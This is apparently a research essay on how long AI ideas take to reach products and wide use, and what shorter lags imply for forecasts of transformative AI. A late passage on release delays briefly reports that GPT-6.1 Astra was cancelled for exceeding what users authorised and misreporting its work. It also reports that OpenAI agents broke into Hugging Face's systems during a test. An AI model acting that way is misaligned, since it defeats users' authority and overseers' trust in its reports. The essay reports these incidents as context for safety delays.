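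The makeup of a list can make lags seem to grow, and patent citations are an example. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that patents cite increasingly old research on human–computer interaction. It also found that, across science, the average gap between a paper and a patent citing it rose from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018. But the main conference on human–computer interaction began in the early 1980s, so patents could not cite twenty-year-old papers from it until the early 2000s. Some of the increase in that field would therefore have happened even if companies had used research just as quickly throughout.

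### Ten more ideas

A better sample takes ideas from a range of years and measures the lag from each idea to the same kinds of events. The table below adds ten ideas to backpropagation and the transformer. Wide use is the year an idea became standard in its field or reached a mass-market service, whichever came first. The lags in brackets are in years.

| Idea | Invention | Commercial introduction | Wide use |
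|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1989 | 1996 (7) | 2012 (23) |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Unclear | 2025 (34) |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 1997 | 2015 (18) | 2015 (18) |
| Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) | 2006 | 2015 (9) | 2015 (9) |
| Attention | 2014 | 2016 (2) | 2016 (2) |
| Diffusion model | 2015 | 2022 (7) | 2022 (7) |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | 2022 (5) | 2022 (5) |
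| Chain of thought | 2022 | 2024 (3) | 2025 (3) |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Unclear | 2023 (1) |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 2023 (under 1) | 2024 (1) |

A convolutional network detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. AT&T's cheque reader and AlexNet were both convolutional networks, so the first row partly repeats the dates for backpropagation. AlexNet's win in 2012 is also an early date for wide use. *Citations Are Late* (2026) found that the share of computer vision papers using deep convolutional networks rose from zero in 2010 to about 79 percent in 2019. If wide use means that most papers in the field use the method, the date falls between 2012 and 2019, and the lag is 23 to 30 years.

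LSTM is a network with a built-in memory that lets it connect a word or sound to one much earlier in the sequence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the standard account in 1997. Google put it into a voicemail service in July 2015, and *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice* (Danko, 2015) announced that it cut transcription errors by 49 percent. The service had used an older statistical method since its launch in 2009, which *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) describes as the state of the art in speech recognition for more than thirty years. Another company may have sold an LSTM product earlier with less publicity, so the 18-year lag is an upper limit.

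CTC, invented in 2006, lets a network learn from recordings and their transcripts without being told which moment of sound matches which letter. Sak, Senior and colleagues announced in *Google voice search* (September 2015) that Google's voice search now used CTC, nine years after its invention.

A mixture of experts divides a network into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each input, which makes a very large model cheaper to run. Companies that sell closed models rarely publish their designs, so the first commercial use is hard to date, but wide use is easier to date. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) lists 13 large open-weight models, which anyone can download, with reports from January 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 12 are mixtures of experts.

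The next three ideas all have debatable dates. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Researchers described the method in 2015, but it made poor pictures until a 2020 paper improved it. OpenAI began selling images from its diffusion model DALL-E 2 in July 2022, seven years after the first paper and two years after the second.

Researchers published the modern version of learning from human feedback in June 2017, the same month as the transformer. OpenAI made models trained this way the default in its API in January 2022 and used the method for ChatGPT that November.

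In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Google researchers described the technique in January 2022. Anyone with access to a suitable model could try it the same day, so the lag was nearly zero if the invention is the prompt itself. In the table, the lag instead ends with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought without being asked. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, to paying users in September 2024, and several other companies had released their own by early 2025.

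The last two ideas are improvements to attention. FlashAttention reorders the calculation so that the chip moves less data. PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, included it within ten months. Barnett notes that its results are mathematically identical to those of ordinary attention, so engineers could adopt it without a large training run to check that it worked. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the network share stored information. Meta used it in Llama 2 eight weeks after the paper appeared.

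### How much of the decline is real

In this sample, the correlation between the lag to wide use and the year of invention is −0.93, and a fitted line falls by 0.8 years per year of invention. But right-truncation alone would produce a steep fall, because an idea from 2023 could have a lag of at most three years by October 2026.

Right-truncation affects the trend much less when the same lags are plotted against the year of wide use. The correlation then shrinks to −0.21, which is too weak to mean anything with ten cases. However, that figure uses a 34-year lag for mixture of experts. In 2017, Google researchers published the version most like today's, in which only a few experts run for each input. Counting from 2017 cuts the lag to 8 years and strengthens the correlation to −0.72. The evidence for a decline that isn't just right-truncation therefore depends mainly on the date of one idea.

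The sample also mixes ideas of very different sizes. The old ones founded areas of research, while FlashAttention and grouped-query attention each improve part of an existing design. The table can include small ideas from the 2020s that matured quickly, but not large ones that are still maturing. It also lacks small ideas from the 1990s that companies adopted within months, mostly because few people remember them.

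Useful but less famous ideas can go unused for a long time, even inside a company that already has them. Microsoft (2018) described a feature of its Cortana assistant that found promises people had made in their emails. More than ten years before work on the feature began, the company's researchers had shown that machine learning could do this. The product team still had to work out what customers wanted from the feature and adapt the research.

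For the newest ideas, the publication date is also a worse guide to when the invention happened. Barnett found that DeepSeek itself developed five of the 17 ideas he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. One of them, a memory-saving form of attention, first appeared in the paper that introduced DeepSeek-V2, the model that used it. Its lag is therefore zero by definition, however long the engineers worked on it. The paper was a reasonable start event when universities published ideas first and firms sold products later, but when a firm publishes an idea on the day it launches the product, the whole lag comes before the paper.

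Pan even found negative lags. He recorded when reinforcement learning methods were added to any of seven training frameworks. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards. A framework is shared software that engineers use to train models, and they can try any method it contains by changing a setting. In five cases, the code for a method was added to a framework before the method's paper appeared. For one of them, REINFORCE++, the code came 55 days earlier.

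### Ideas still waiting

Every idea in the table succeeded, but others from the same years have not become standard. In October 2014, researchers at DeepMind described the neural Turing machine, a network that learns to write to and read from a separate memory, somewhat like a computer. In October 2017, Hinton and two colleagues published the capsule network, a design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. By October 2026, these ideas were twelve and nine years old, and neither was a standard method in any large field.

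Leaving them out makes lags look shorter, but nobody knows what number to put in for them. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) applied it to the time that papers take to lead to patents or software. It estimates the share of ideas still waiting after *t* years as

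*S*(*t*) = ∏(1 − *d*/*n*)

The product runs over every lag up to *t* at which an idea finished. For each of these lags, *n* is the number of ideas still waiting just before it and *d* is the number that finished at it. An unfinished idea counts in *n* only at lags up to its present age.

Adding the two unfinished ideas to the ten finished ones gives twelve. Two finish after one year, and one each after two, three, five and seven years, which leaves exactly half unfinished. The next finishes after nine years, so the median lag is about eight years, compared with six for the finished ideas alone.

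Even eight is probably too low. There are far more than two unsuccessful ideas from those decades, and adding ten old ones would leave the sample without a median, because at least half the ideas would still be unfinished. The estimator also assumes that an unfinished idea is as likely to finish as any other that has gone unfinished for as long, which overstates the chances of an idea that most researchers have given up on.

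Pan's data show the effect on a much larger scale. Among recent methods that entered a framework and have an exact date, the median lag was 30 days. GSPO entered its first framework in three days, and four more added it within a week. But of 1,598 papers proposing a general method between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 had reached any framework by October 2026. Of the 769 papers from 2025, all of which had been out for at least nine months, 31 (4 percent) had reached one. The typical method has therefore gone far longer than 30 days without being added to a framework, and may never be added.

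A method's chance of entering a framework quickly has also fallen. Between five and seven methods from each quarter's papers entered one within 180 days, but the number of papers rose from 72 to 386, so the share fell from 6.9 percent to 1.3 percent. A forecaster who looked only at the successful methods would miss this decline because their lags stayed short.

The successful methods were also unusual in that their papers more often tested very large models and more often made a small change to an existing formula. Entering a framework is a weak test of adoption, since it makes a method available but doesn't mean anyone uses it. Other projects have stricter entry rules. Pan notes that scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, usually accepts a new algorithm only if it is at least three years old and has 200 citations. No method could enter the library within 30 days under this rule,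 however good it was.

Computer science as a whole shows similar patterns. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025) followed 200,000 papers from 1980 to 2022. It reports a lag of 10 to 15 years before papers lead to patents, and about 5 years before vision and language papers lead to shared code. But only 4 percent of AI papers led to patents and 18 percent to code, so these lags can't describe a typical paper.

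An idea can also be finished in one field but not in another. *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026) measured how long research on AI and music took to adopt three families of new methods. Research on generating music took an average of four months, research on music education more than four years, and research on music and health five years. The health average excludes diffusion models because no health study in the data had used them yet.

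Claims about shrinking lags within AI face the same difficulty. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) found that scientists' use of a language model typically peaks about 3.6 years after its release, and that newer models peak sooner. A model whose use is still growing has no peak to measure yet, so the newest models can contribute only early peaks.

### What the fitted curves predict

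The curves fitted to Lynn's averages give a lag for any year, so a forecaster can compare the curves' predictions for AI inventions with the actual lags. Lynn's lags run from a proven discovery to a first sale, so the AI lags should also end at commercial introduction. Ten AI ideas have a usable date for that event: the eight dated in the table above, backpropagation (six years to the fraud detector Falcon) and the transformer (2.4 years to Google Search).

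| | Invention of 1986 | Invention of 2017 | Average for all ten ideas | Average for the four oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn, straight line | 0.3 | −13.3 | −9.6 | −3.5 |
| Lynn, exponential | 8.2 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Lynn, floor of 6.7 years | 11.2 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Lynn, floor of 10 years | 12.6 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Household products, straight line | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Measured | 3 to 10 (backpropagation) | 2.4 to 3.3 (transformer) | 6.0 | 10.0 |

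The straight line through Lynn's averages gives an average lag of almost minus ten years for the ten ideas, which is impossible. Even if every negative value is read as zero, the line doesn't fit. It reached zero in 1987, before nine of the ten ideas were invented, but those nine still took an average of six years to reach a first sale.

The line through the household products is much more consistent with the AI lags, but only because its prediction intervals are so wide. For an invention of 2017, it gives a lag of four years with a 95 percent prediction interval from −10 to 18 years. For 1986, the interval is −7 to 18. All ten AI lags fall inside the intervals for their years, but so would almost any lag under 18 years. The comparison is also rough because the products' lags run from the last patent to substantial sales.

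That leaves the exponential and the two curves with a floor. For backpropagation and the transformer, the exponential comes closest, with predicted lags of 8.2 and 4.7 years. But two cases aren't enough to reject the other two curves, because individual lags vary widely. Even in the household data, the range for one product ran from about a sixth of the typical lag to about six times it. If the typical lag were eleven years, that range would start below two years, so a product after 2.4 years would not be very surprising even with a ten-year floor.

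The full sample of ten ideas seems to show which curve fits best. The average lag is 6.0 years, with a 95 percent range of about 2.4 to 9.6. The exponential's average of 5.6 years is well inside that range, the average for the curve with the lower floor is at its edge, and the average for the curve with the ten-year floor is outside it.

This result doesn't hold after accounting for right-truncation. Six of the ten ideas date from 2014 or later, so their lags can't be much over twelve years yet, and any slow ideas from those years are missing from the sample. Only the four oldest ideas had time to show a lag as long as LSTM's 18 years. Their lags averaged 10.0 years, which is closest to the curve with a 6.7-year floor. With so few cases, the range for that average is about 1 to 19 years, so all three curves fit.

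Wissner-Gross's 18-year average doesn't help in choosing between the fitted curves. It is far above every prediction for inventions of the 1980s, but he measures lags to famous results instead of first sales. The two can differ greatly, as with backpropagation, where Falcon was detecting fraud twenty years before AlexNet won its contest.

### How many more cases it would take

The number of ideas needed depends on how much their lags vary and how far apart the predictions are. For an 80 percent chance of rejecting a wrong curve at the usual 95 percent level, the approximate number is

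*n* = 7.85 × *s*²/*d*²

Here *s* is the spread of individual lags around their average and *d* is the gap between the two predictions. The spread among the ten AI ideas is about five years. It could easily be ten years in a less selective sample, since PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976) describes large variation among Lynn's 20 innovations, mainly in the time before product development began.

| Comparison for inventions of 2017 | Gap in predictions | Ideas needed if the spread is 5 years | Ideas needed if the spread is 10 years |
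|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential or floor of 10 years | 6.4 years | About 5 | About 20 |
| Exponential or floor of 6.7 years | 4.2 years | About 11 | About 45 |

These numbers are low because they were calculated as if each curve were exactly right, although Lynn's averages leave all of them uncertain. Showing that AI lags are falling at all would take many more cases. Between 1986 and 2023, the exponential falls by only 0.11 years per year. A researcher would need about 120 ideas, with invention dates spaced evenly over forty years, to detect a decline that slow among lags with a spread of five years.

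The ideas would also have to come from a list compiled without knowledge of how they turned out, such as every method presented at a major conference in a given year. The researcher would need to track them until even the long lags had ended. For a list from 2017, that would mean tracking them until about 2035 to catch another lag as long as LSTM's. The researcher could use lists from the 1990s and early 2000s now, but would learn only about the lags of that period.

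## Why AI ideas waited, and which steps still take time

Even a sample of a hundred AI ideas would show only whether lags had changed, not why. Forecasters need to know the cause because a trend lasts only as long as its cause does. One likely cause is computing power. On this account, researchers can't make an idea work until they have enough computing power, data and supporting techniques, and an idea's date affects its lag only because all three have grown over time.

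### The wait for computing power

AI researchers use "compute" to mean the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose an idea needs an amount *R*, the most anybody can spend on it today is *A*, and *A* multiplies by *g* every year. After *w* years the available compute is *A* × *g*^*w*. Setting this equal to *R* and taking logarithms gives the wait:

*w* = ln(*R*/*A*) / ln(*g*)

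The wait is proportional to the logarithm of the gap *R*/*A*, so an idea that needs a million times the available compute waits only twice as long as one that needs a thousand times.

Training compute began growing much faster around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) examined 121 milestone systems and found that training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning, or 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. That roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold.

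The table gives the wait in years. The middle column is the current yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold, which matters if training compute can't keep growing faster than chip production.

| Compute needed, relative to what is available | 1.5-fold yearly growth | 2.5-fold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 times | 34 | 15 | 9 |

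An idea that needed a million times more computing power than was available would therefore have waited about 34 years at the old growth rate but only about nine at the recent one, even if nobody had become quicker at developing ideas. Because the old rate is uncertain, the first figure could be anywhere from 28 to 48 years.

### The 26 years after backpropagation

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames the delay between the 1986 backpropagation paper and AlexNet largely on unsuitable machines. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations and done all at once. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s worked through instructions one at a time and fetched data over a single narrow channel, which made networks with many layers impractical to train.

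Researchers were already arguing for parallel machines in the early 1980s. Several of the machines engineers then built were better suited to the logic programs popular in AI at the time than to neural networks. Chips designed for neural networks followed in the 1990s, but they never had enough buyers to pay for their development.

The solution was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip developed for video games. GPUs draw images quickly by doing many simple calculations at the same time, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. Hooker reports that a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 for a network that classified cats, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

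AI has depended on hardware since the field began. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk to chip engineers, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware" and noted that the perceptron, an early neural network, stored its connection strengths in motor-driven dials.

AlexNet was far out of reach in 1989. That year, LeCun's group at AT&T trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten postcode digits. The network did about 64,000 multiplications per image, and the group showed it 167,693 images, counting repeats, which took three days on a workstation. AlexNet did about 0.7 billion multiplications per photograph, and its developers trained it on 1.2 million photographs about 90 times each. By this rough calculation, training AlexNet took about seven million times as much compute as training the 1989 network.

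For a gap that size, the formula gives a wait of 39 years at 1.5-fold growth, or 32 years at the fastest rate in the pre-2010 range. The actual wait was 23 years. GPUs explain part of the difference, since they gave researchers far more compute than ordinary processors would have. The starting point explains more of it, because somebody in 1989 could have used more compute than one workstation provided in three days. If they could have used about 600 times as much, equal to running that workstation for five years, the formula would give 23 years. The formula is therefore better at explaining why a wait lasted decades than at predicting its exact length.

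The 1989 network lacked later training techniques as well as compute. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than the original. He had to approximate the original images, which have probably been lost. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added techniques from the following three decades. One was to shift the training images slightly to give the network more varied examples. Another was dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

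With these and a few other changes, the errors fell from 82 to 32. The improved version would have taken almost twelve days on the 1989 workstation instead of three, which was still feasible. Researchers could have cut the errors by about 60 percent without a faster computer if they had known what to try.

More data helped too. When Karpathy gave the plain 1989 network about seven times as many digits, its errors fell from 82 to 54, which fits Wissner-Gross's suspicion that AI often lacked datasets. But making 100 passes through those 50,000 digits would have taken about three months on the old workstation, so the extra data would have been of little use without extra compute. Karpathy concluded that any large further gain would have required a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer.

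AlexNet needed all of these things. Its developers used dropout, altered copies of the training images and a simpler rule for how strongly each unit responds, all of which Karpathy also used. ImageNet dates only from 2009, and Hinton's group first described dropout in 2012, the year of the contest. Dropout adds hardly any calculation per image, so hardware limits don't explain why it came so late.

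### Whether researchers neglected neural networks

Techniques like dropout may have come late because few people were looking for them. Lexalytics' *Dude, Where's My Neural Net?*, an informal history, claims that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended interest in neural networks. The book may help explain why so few people tried to train networks in the 1970s, but it does not explain the 26 years after 1986 well.

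Hooker's account of software provides better evidence for later neglect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to rules and logic but awkward for neural networks. Convenient software for neural networks was scarce until the 2000s. Hooker thinks rule-based AI was popular partly because it suited LISP and Prolog. If so, the hardware and software of the time partly caused the neglect, and the two explanations overlap.

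One way to separate them is to look at people who did not neglect the idea. AT&T had skilled researchers, money and a product that banks wanted, yet its networks of the 1990s could read cheques but could not come close to recognising objects in ordinary photographs. This suggests that enthusiasm alone was not enough.

But hardware may not explain the whole wait. Hooker cites work on training neural networks with GPUs from as early as 2004, eight years before AlexNet, and AlexNet ran on only two consumer graphics cards. If computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, a machine a hundred times as expensive as those cards could have done the same calculations about eleven years earlier. A large company could have afforded that in 2001 if its managers had expected the result. Neglect may therefore account for as much as a decade of the wait, although the money would probably have been wasted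 without a dataset like ImageNet. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and this estimate is uncertain for the same reason.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

Some ideas are hard to recognise as good until compute is plentiful. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with the older LSTM networks at a range of sizes. They measured the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the gain is 10, a transformer trained with one unit of compute does as well as an LSTM trained with ten.

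The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times less at a higher level. Extending the fitted curves gives a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, even an early style of transformer trained by an inefficient rule has a gain of about 350. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as different ways of encoding word positions, gave less than a twofold gain and helped about as much at every size.

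The second idea that proved useful at scale was a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. OpenAI researchers published one rule in 2020, based partly on small models. In 2022 DeepMind published a better one, known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results within the range OpenAI tested and diverge beyond it, so researchers had little chance of noticing the first rule's error without larger models.

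Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient at the largest scales, but less than 100 times more efficient at small scales. The transformer and the new scaling rule account for 88 percent of the large-scale gain, measured in logarithms so that successive gains add up.

This helps explain why the transformer's lag was so short. When Google published it in 2017, research budgets were already large enough to make its advantage obvious. Someone who tried the same design on a workstation in the 1990s might have seen a small improvement and abandoned it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better, in which case small experiments would lead researchers to reject them.

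The larger gains are extrapolations, because the biggest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model of 2023. The results also depend on how well the LSTMs were tuned. Researchers have spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so better tuning could shrink the gap. The finding that the gain grows with compute is more secure than any particular figure for 2023.

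These results also complicate the formula, because it treats the required compute as fixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. If the requirement falls by a factor *h* every year, the wait becomes ln(*R*/*A*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*). At fivefold annual growth in compute, this would cut the wait for a millionfold gap from nine years to a little over six. But if efficiency gains come from growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, slower compute growth would lower *h* as well as *g*, and both changes would lengthen the wait.

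### Why a curve fitted to dates can fail in either direction

If compute determines how long an idea waits, a curve that relates lags to calendar years can be badly wrong even when it fits past data perfectly. Suppose every new idea needs exactly a million times the compute available when somebody has it, and compute grew 1.5-fold a year until 2010 and 4.4-fold a year afterwards (doubling every 5.6 months).

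| Year of the idea | Wait | Year it has enough compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 34 years | 1984 |
| 1970 | 34 years | 2004 |
| 1990 | 24 years | 2014 |
| 2000 | 17 years | 2017 |
| 2010 | 9 years | 2019 |
| 2020 | 9 years | 2029 |

A historian working in 2005 would have seen waits of 34 years for ideas from both 1950 and 1970. Predicting the same wait for an idea from 2000 would have given twice the actual figure. A historian working in 2020 could have drawn a straight line through the waits for ideas from 1990, 2000 and 2010. That line falls by 0.73 years per year and reaches zero in late 2022, but the wait for the idea from 2020 is still nine years.

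The lag in this example falls because growth sped up once, and it stops falling when the whole wait is within the faster period. If growth later slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the lag would rise, which a curve that only falls could not predict. New ideas with the same gap would then wait 15 years, longer than those of 2010.

Real ideas also need different amounts of compute. Astral Codex Ten argues that the next idea won't have to wait for scale. If so, *R* is no larger than *A*, and this part of the wait is zero at any growth rate. That is plausible for an idea that makes better use of existing data centres.

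A near-zero lag is less plausible for an idea that doesn't suit existing AI chips, because *A* should include only compute that the idea can use. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design that has never become a standard method. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could similarly hold back the use of diffusion models to generate text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence what chipmakers build. But Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million, and chipmakers need to expect more than three years of use to justify it. They are therefore unlikely to design one for an unproven idea.

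### Limits on chips, power and spending

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely, and most of that growth comes from spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together, these increase training compute about 5.2-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that pace, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend more than $500 billion on one five years later.

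If spending stopped rising and only the chips improved, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year, almost exactly the old rate. Closing a millionfold gap would again take more than thirty years.

Chip production is already growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading companies can outpace production for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. A company with a tenth of the world's supply could increase its computing power fivefold a year for just over three years before it needed the entire supply. Epoch AI expects growth at the top companies to depend more closely on total production within a few years. Speeding up production would then be difficult, because investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

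Power and construction also slow the pace. Companies need about two years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes use. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Capacity at the largest site would therefore grow a little more than twofold a year, though a company can spread one training run across several sites.

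Longer training runs have been another source of growth. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, since a developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish sooner. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90 percent range of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

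None of these limits has clearly slowed the largest training runs yet, and Epoch AI expects the trends to continue through 2030. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Still, a forecaster who expects short waits into the 2030s is assuming either that spending will keep multiplying or that the missing idea will need little more compute than companies already have.

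### From a working method to a released model

Even with enough compute, developers still have to turn an idea into a product. If the idea changes the basic design of a language model, they first train a new model on a very large body of text, then train it further on human judgments and on tasks with checkable answers. Next they test whether the model is dangerous or easy to misuse, and they often release it to a few customers before everyone else.

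The first step alone can take months. If the longest training runs reach nine months in 2027 and have been growing 1.4-fold a year, they lasted about six months in 2026. The time from the end of training to release varies more. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. The company then spent about seven months, until the model's release in March 2023, evaluating it, attacking it to find weaknesses and improving its safeguards.

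Some later models moved faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, after a review of its behaviour. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave only selected partners access to the model, for defensive security work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The six weeks are counted from the start of internal use, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's seven months, which are counted from the end of training.

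GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay the model because of its cyber capabilities. This was possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI had also discovered that its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both developments as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

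The delay was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, and a longer hold on larger runs for future versions. One of those larger runs restarted on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and promised access for paying ChatGPT users within days. *GPT 6*, a commentator's page of unconfirmed estimates, says Astra's initial training ended in about July. If that is right, further training, testing and the delay together took roughly two months.

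In late September OpenAI scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reported that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI said it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release of a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later. In the meantime OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, resuming only after it cut off their internet access.

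Safety work can slow training as well as release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new controls would increase the compute needed for parts of its training by about 20 percent. Even if that applied to all training, the formula suggests a delay of only about six weeks, because compute growing fivefold a year increases by 20 percent in that time. OpenAI now also requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as intended, before its own staff can use it.

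Companies could shorten most of these steps if they accepted more risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. In February Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Release dates also depend on the country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases between June 2018 and May 2026 and reports that companies sometimes launched models late in the EU and UK, or not at all.

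For an idea that requires a new large model, these steps do set a practical minimum lag of months. Six months of training followed by two to seven months of further work gives a lag of eight to thirteen months, or somewhat less if the steps overlap. Some published lags are shorter. Llama 2 was released with grouped-query attention eight weeks after the idea was published, but training a model of that size takes longer than eight weeks, so Meta's engineers had probably adopted the idea before publication.

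The minimum lag is much shorter for an idea that needs no new model. Chain-of-thought prompting required no training, and a technique for further training can improve an existing model within weeks or months. An idea that needs different chips would take much longer, because the company would have to spend two or three years designing the chips and about two years building a large data centre before the training run. A company willing to take the risk could do some of this work at the same time.

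## How much shorter lags would change a forecast of transformative AI

Shorter lags would make a forecast of transformative AI earlier if researchers still lack an idea they need. If they already have all the necessary ideas, shorter lags make it harder to explain why transformative AI hasn't arrived yet.

### Existing ideas or a missing one

The forecast can be written as a sum:

arrival date = date of the last needed idea + lag

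The lag here runs from the publication of the last idea needed for transformative AI to transformative AI, so it is longer than the lag to a first product. If existing ideas suffice, that last idea has already been published and only the length of the lag is unknown. Otherwise, somebody has to find the missing idea before the lag can start.

Suppose a forecaster in June 2017, when the transformer paper appeared, gave even odds that the ideas known by then would suffice. Suppose also that lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* years. This means that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any given year of waiting, however long people have waited already. By the end of 2026, about 9.5 years have passed without it. If existing ideas suffice, the probability of such a long wait is exp(−9.5/*m*). If the last needed idea is one that nobody has found yet, the wait was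 certain. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability that the 2017 ideas suffice:

*q* = exp(−9.5/*m*) / (exp(−9.5/*m*) + 1)

With a mean lag of 25 years, exp(−9.5/25) is 0.68 and *q* is 41 percent. With a mean lag of five years, they are 0.15 and 13 percent. Each further year without transformative AI cuts the odds on existing ideas by about 4 percent if the mean lag is 25 years, and by about 18 percent if it is five years.

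The probability of arrival in the next ten years also depends on how quickly researchers find a missing idea. Suppose they do so at a constant rate *λ* of 5 percent a year. Writing *μ* for 1/*m*, the ten-year probability is 1 − exp(−10*μ*) if existing ideas suffice. If an idea is missing, it is

1 − (*μ*·exp(−10*λ*) − *λ*·exp(−10*μ*)) / (*μ* − *λ*)

The last column below weights these two probabilities by *q* and 1 − *q*.

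| Mean lag | Chance that the 2017 ideas suffice | Ten-year chance if they do | Ten-year chance if an idea is missing | Ten-year chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 41% | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| 10 years | 28% | 63% | 15% | 29% |
| 5 years | 13% | 86% | 24% | 32% |
| 2 years | 1% | 99% | 33% | 33% |
| Zero | 0% | — | 39% | 39% |

Cutting the mean lag from 25 years to five makes existing ideas seem much less likely to be enough, but it raises the overall chance of transformative AI from 18 to 32 percent. Most of that gain comes from cutting the lag from 25 years to ten. Cutting it from ten years to two adds only four or five percentage points, because the gain from a missing idea maturing faster is barely larger than the loss from lower confidence in existing ideas. Even with no lag, the chance is only 39 percent, because someone still has to find the missing idea.

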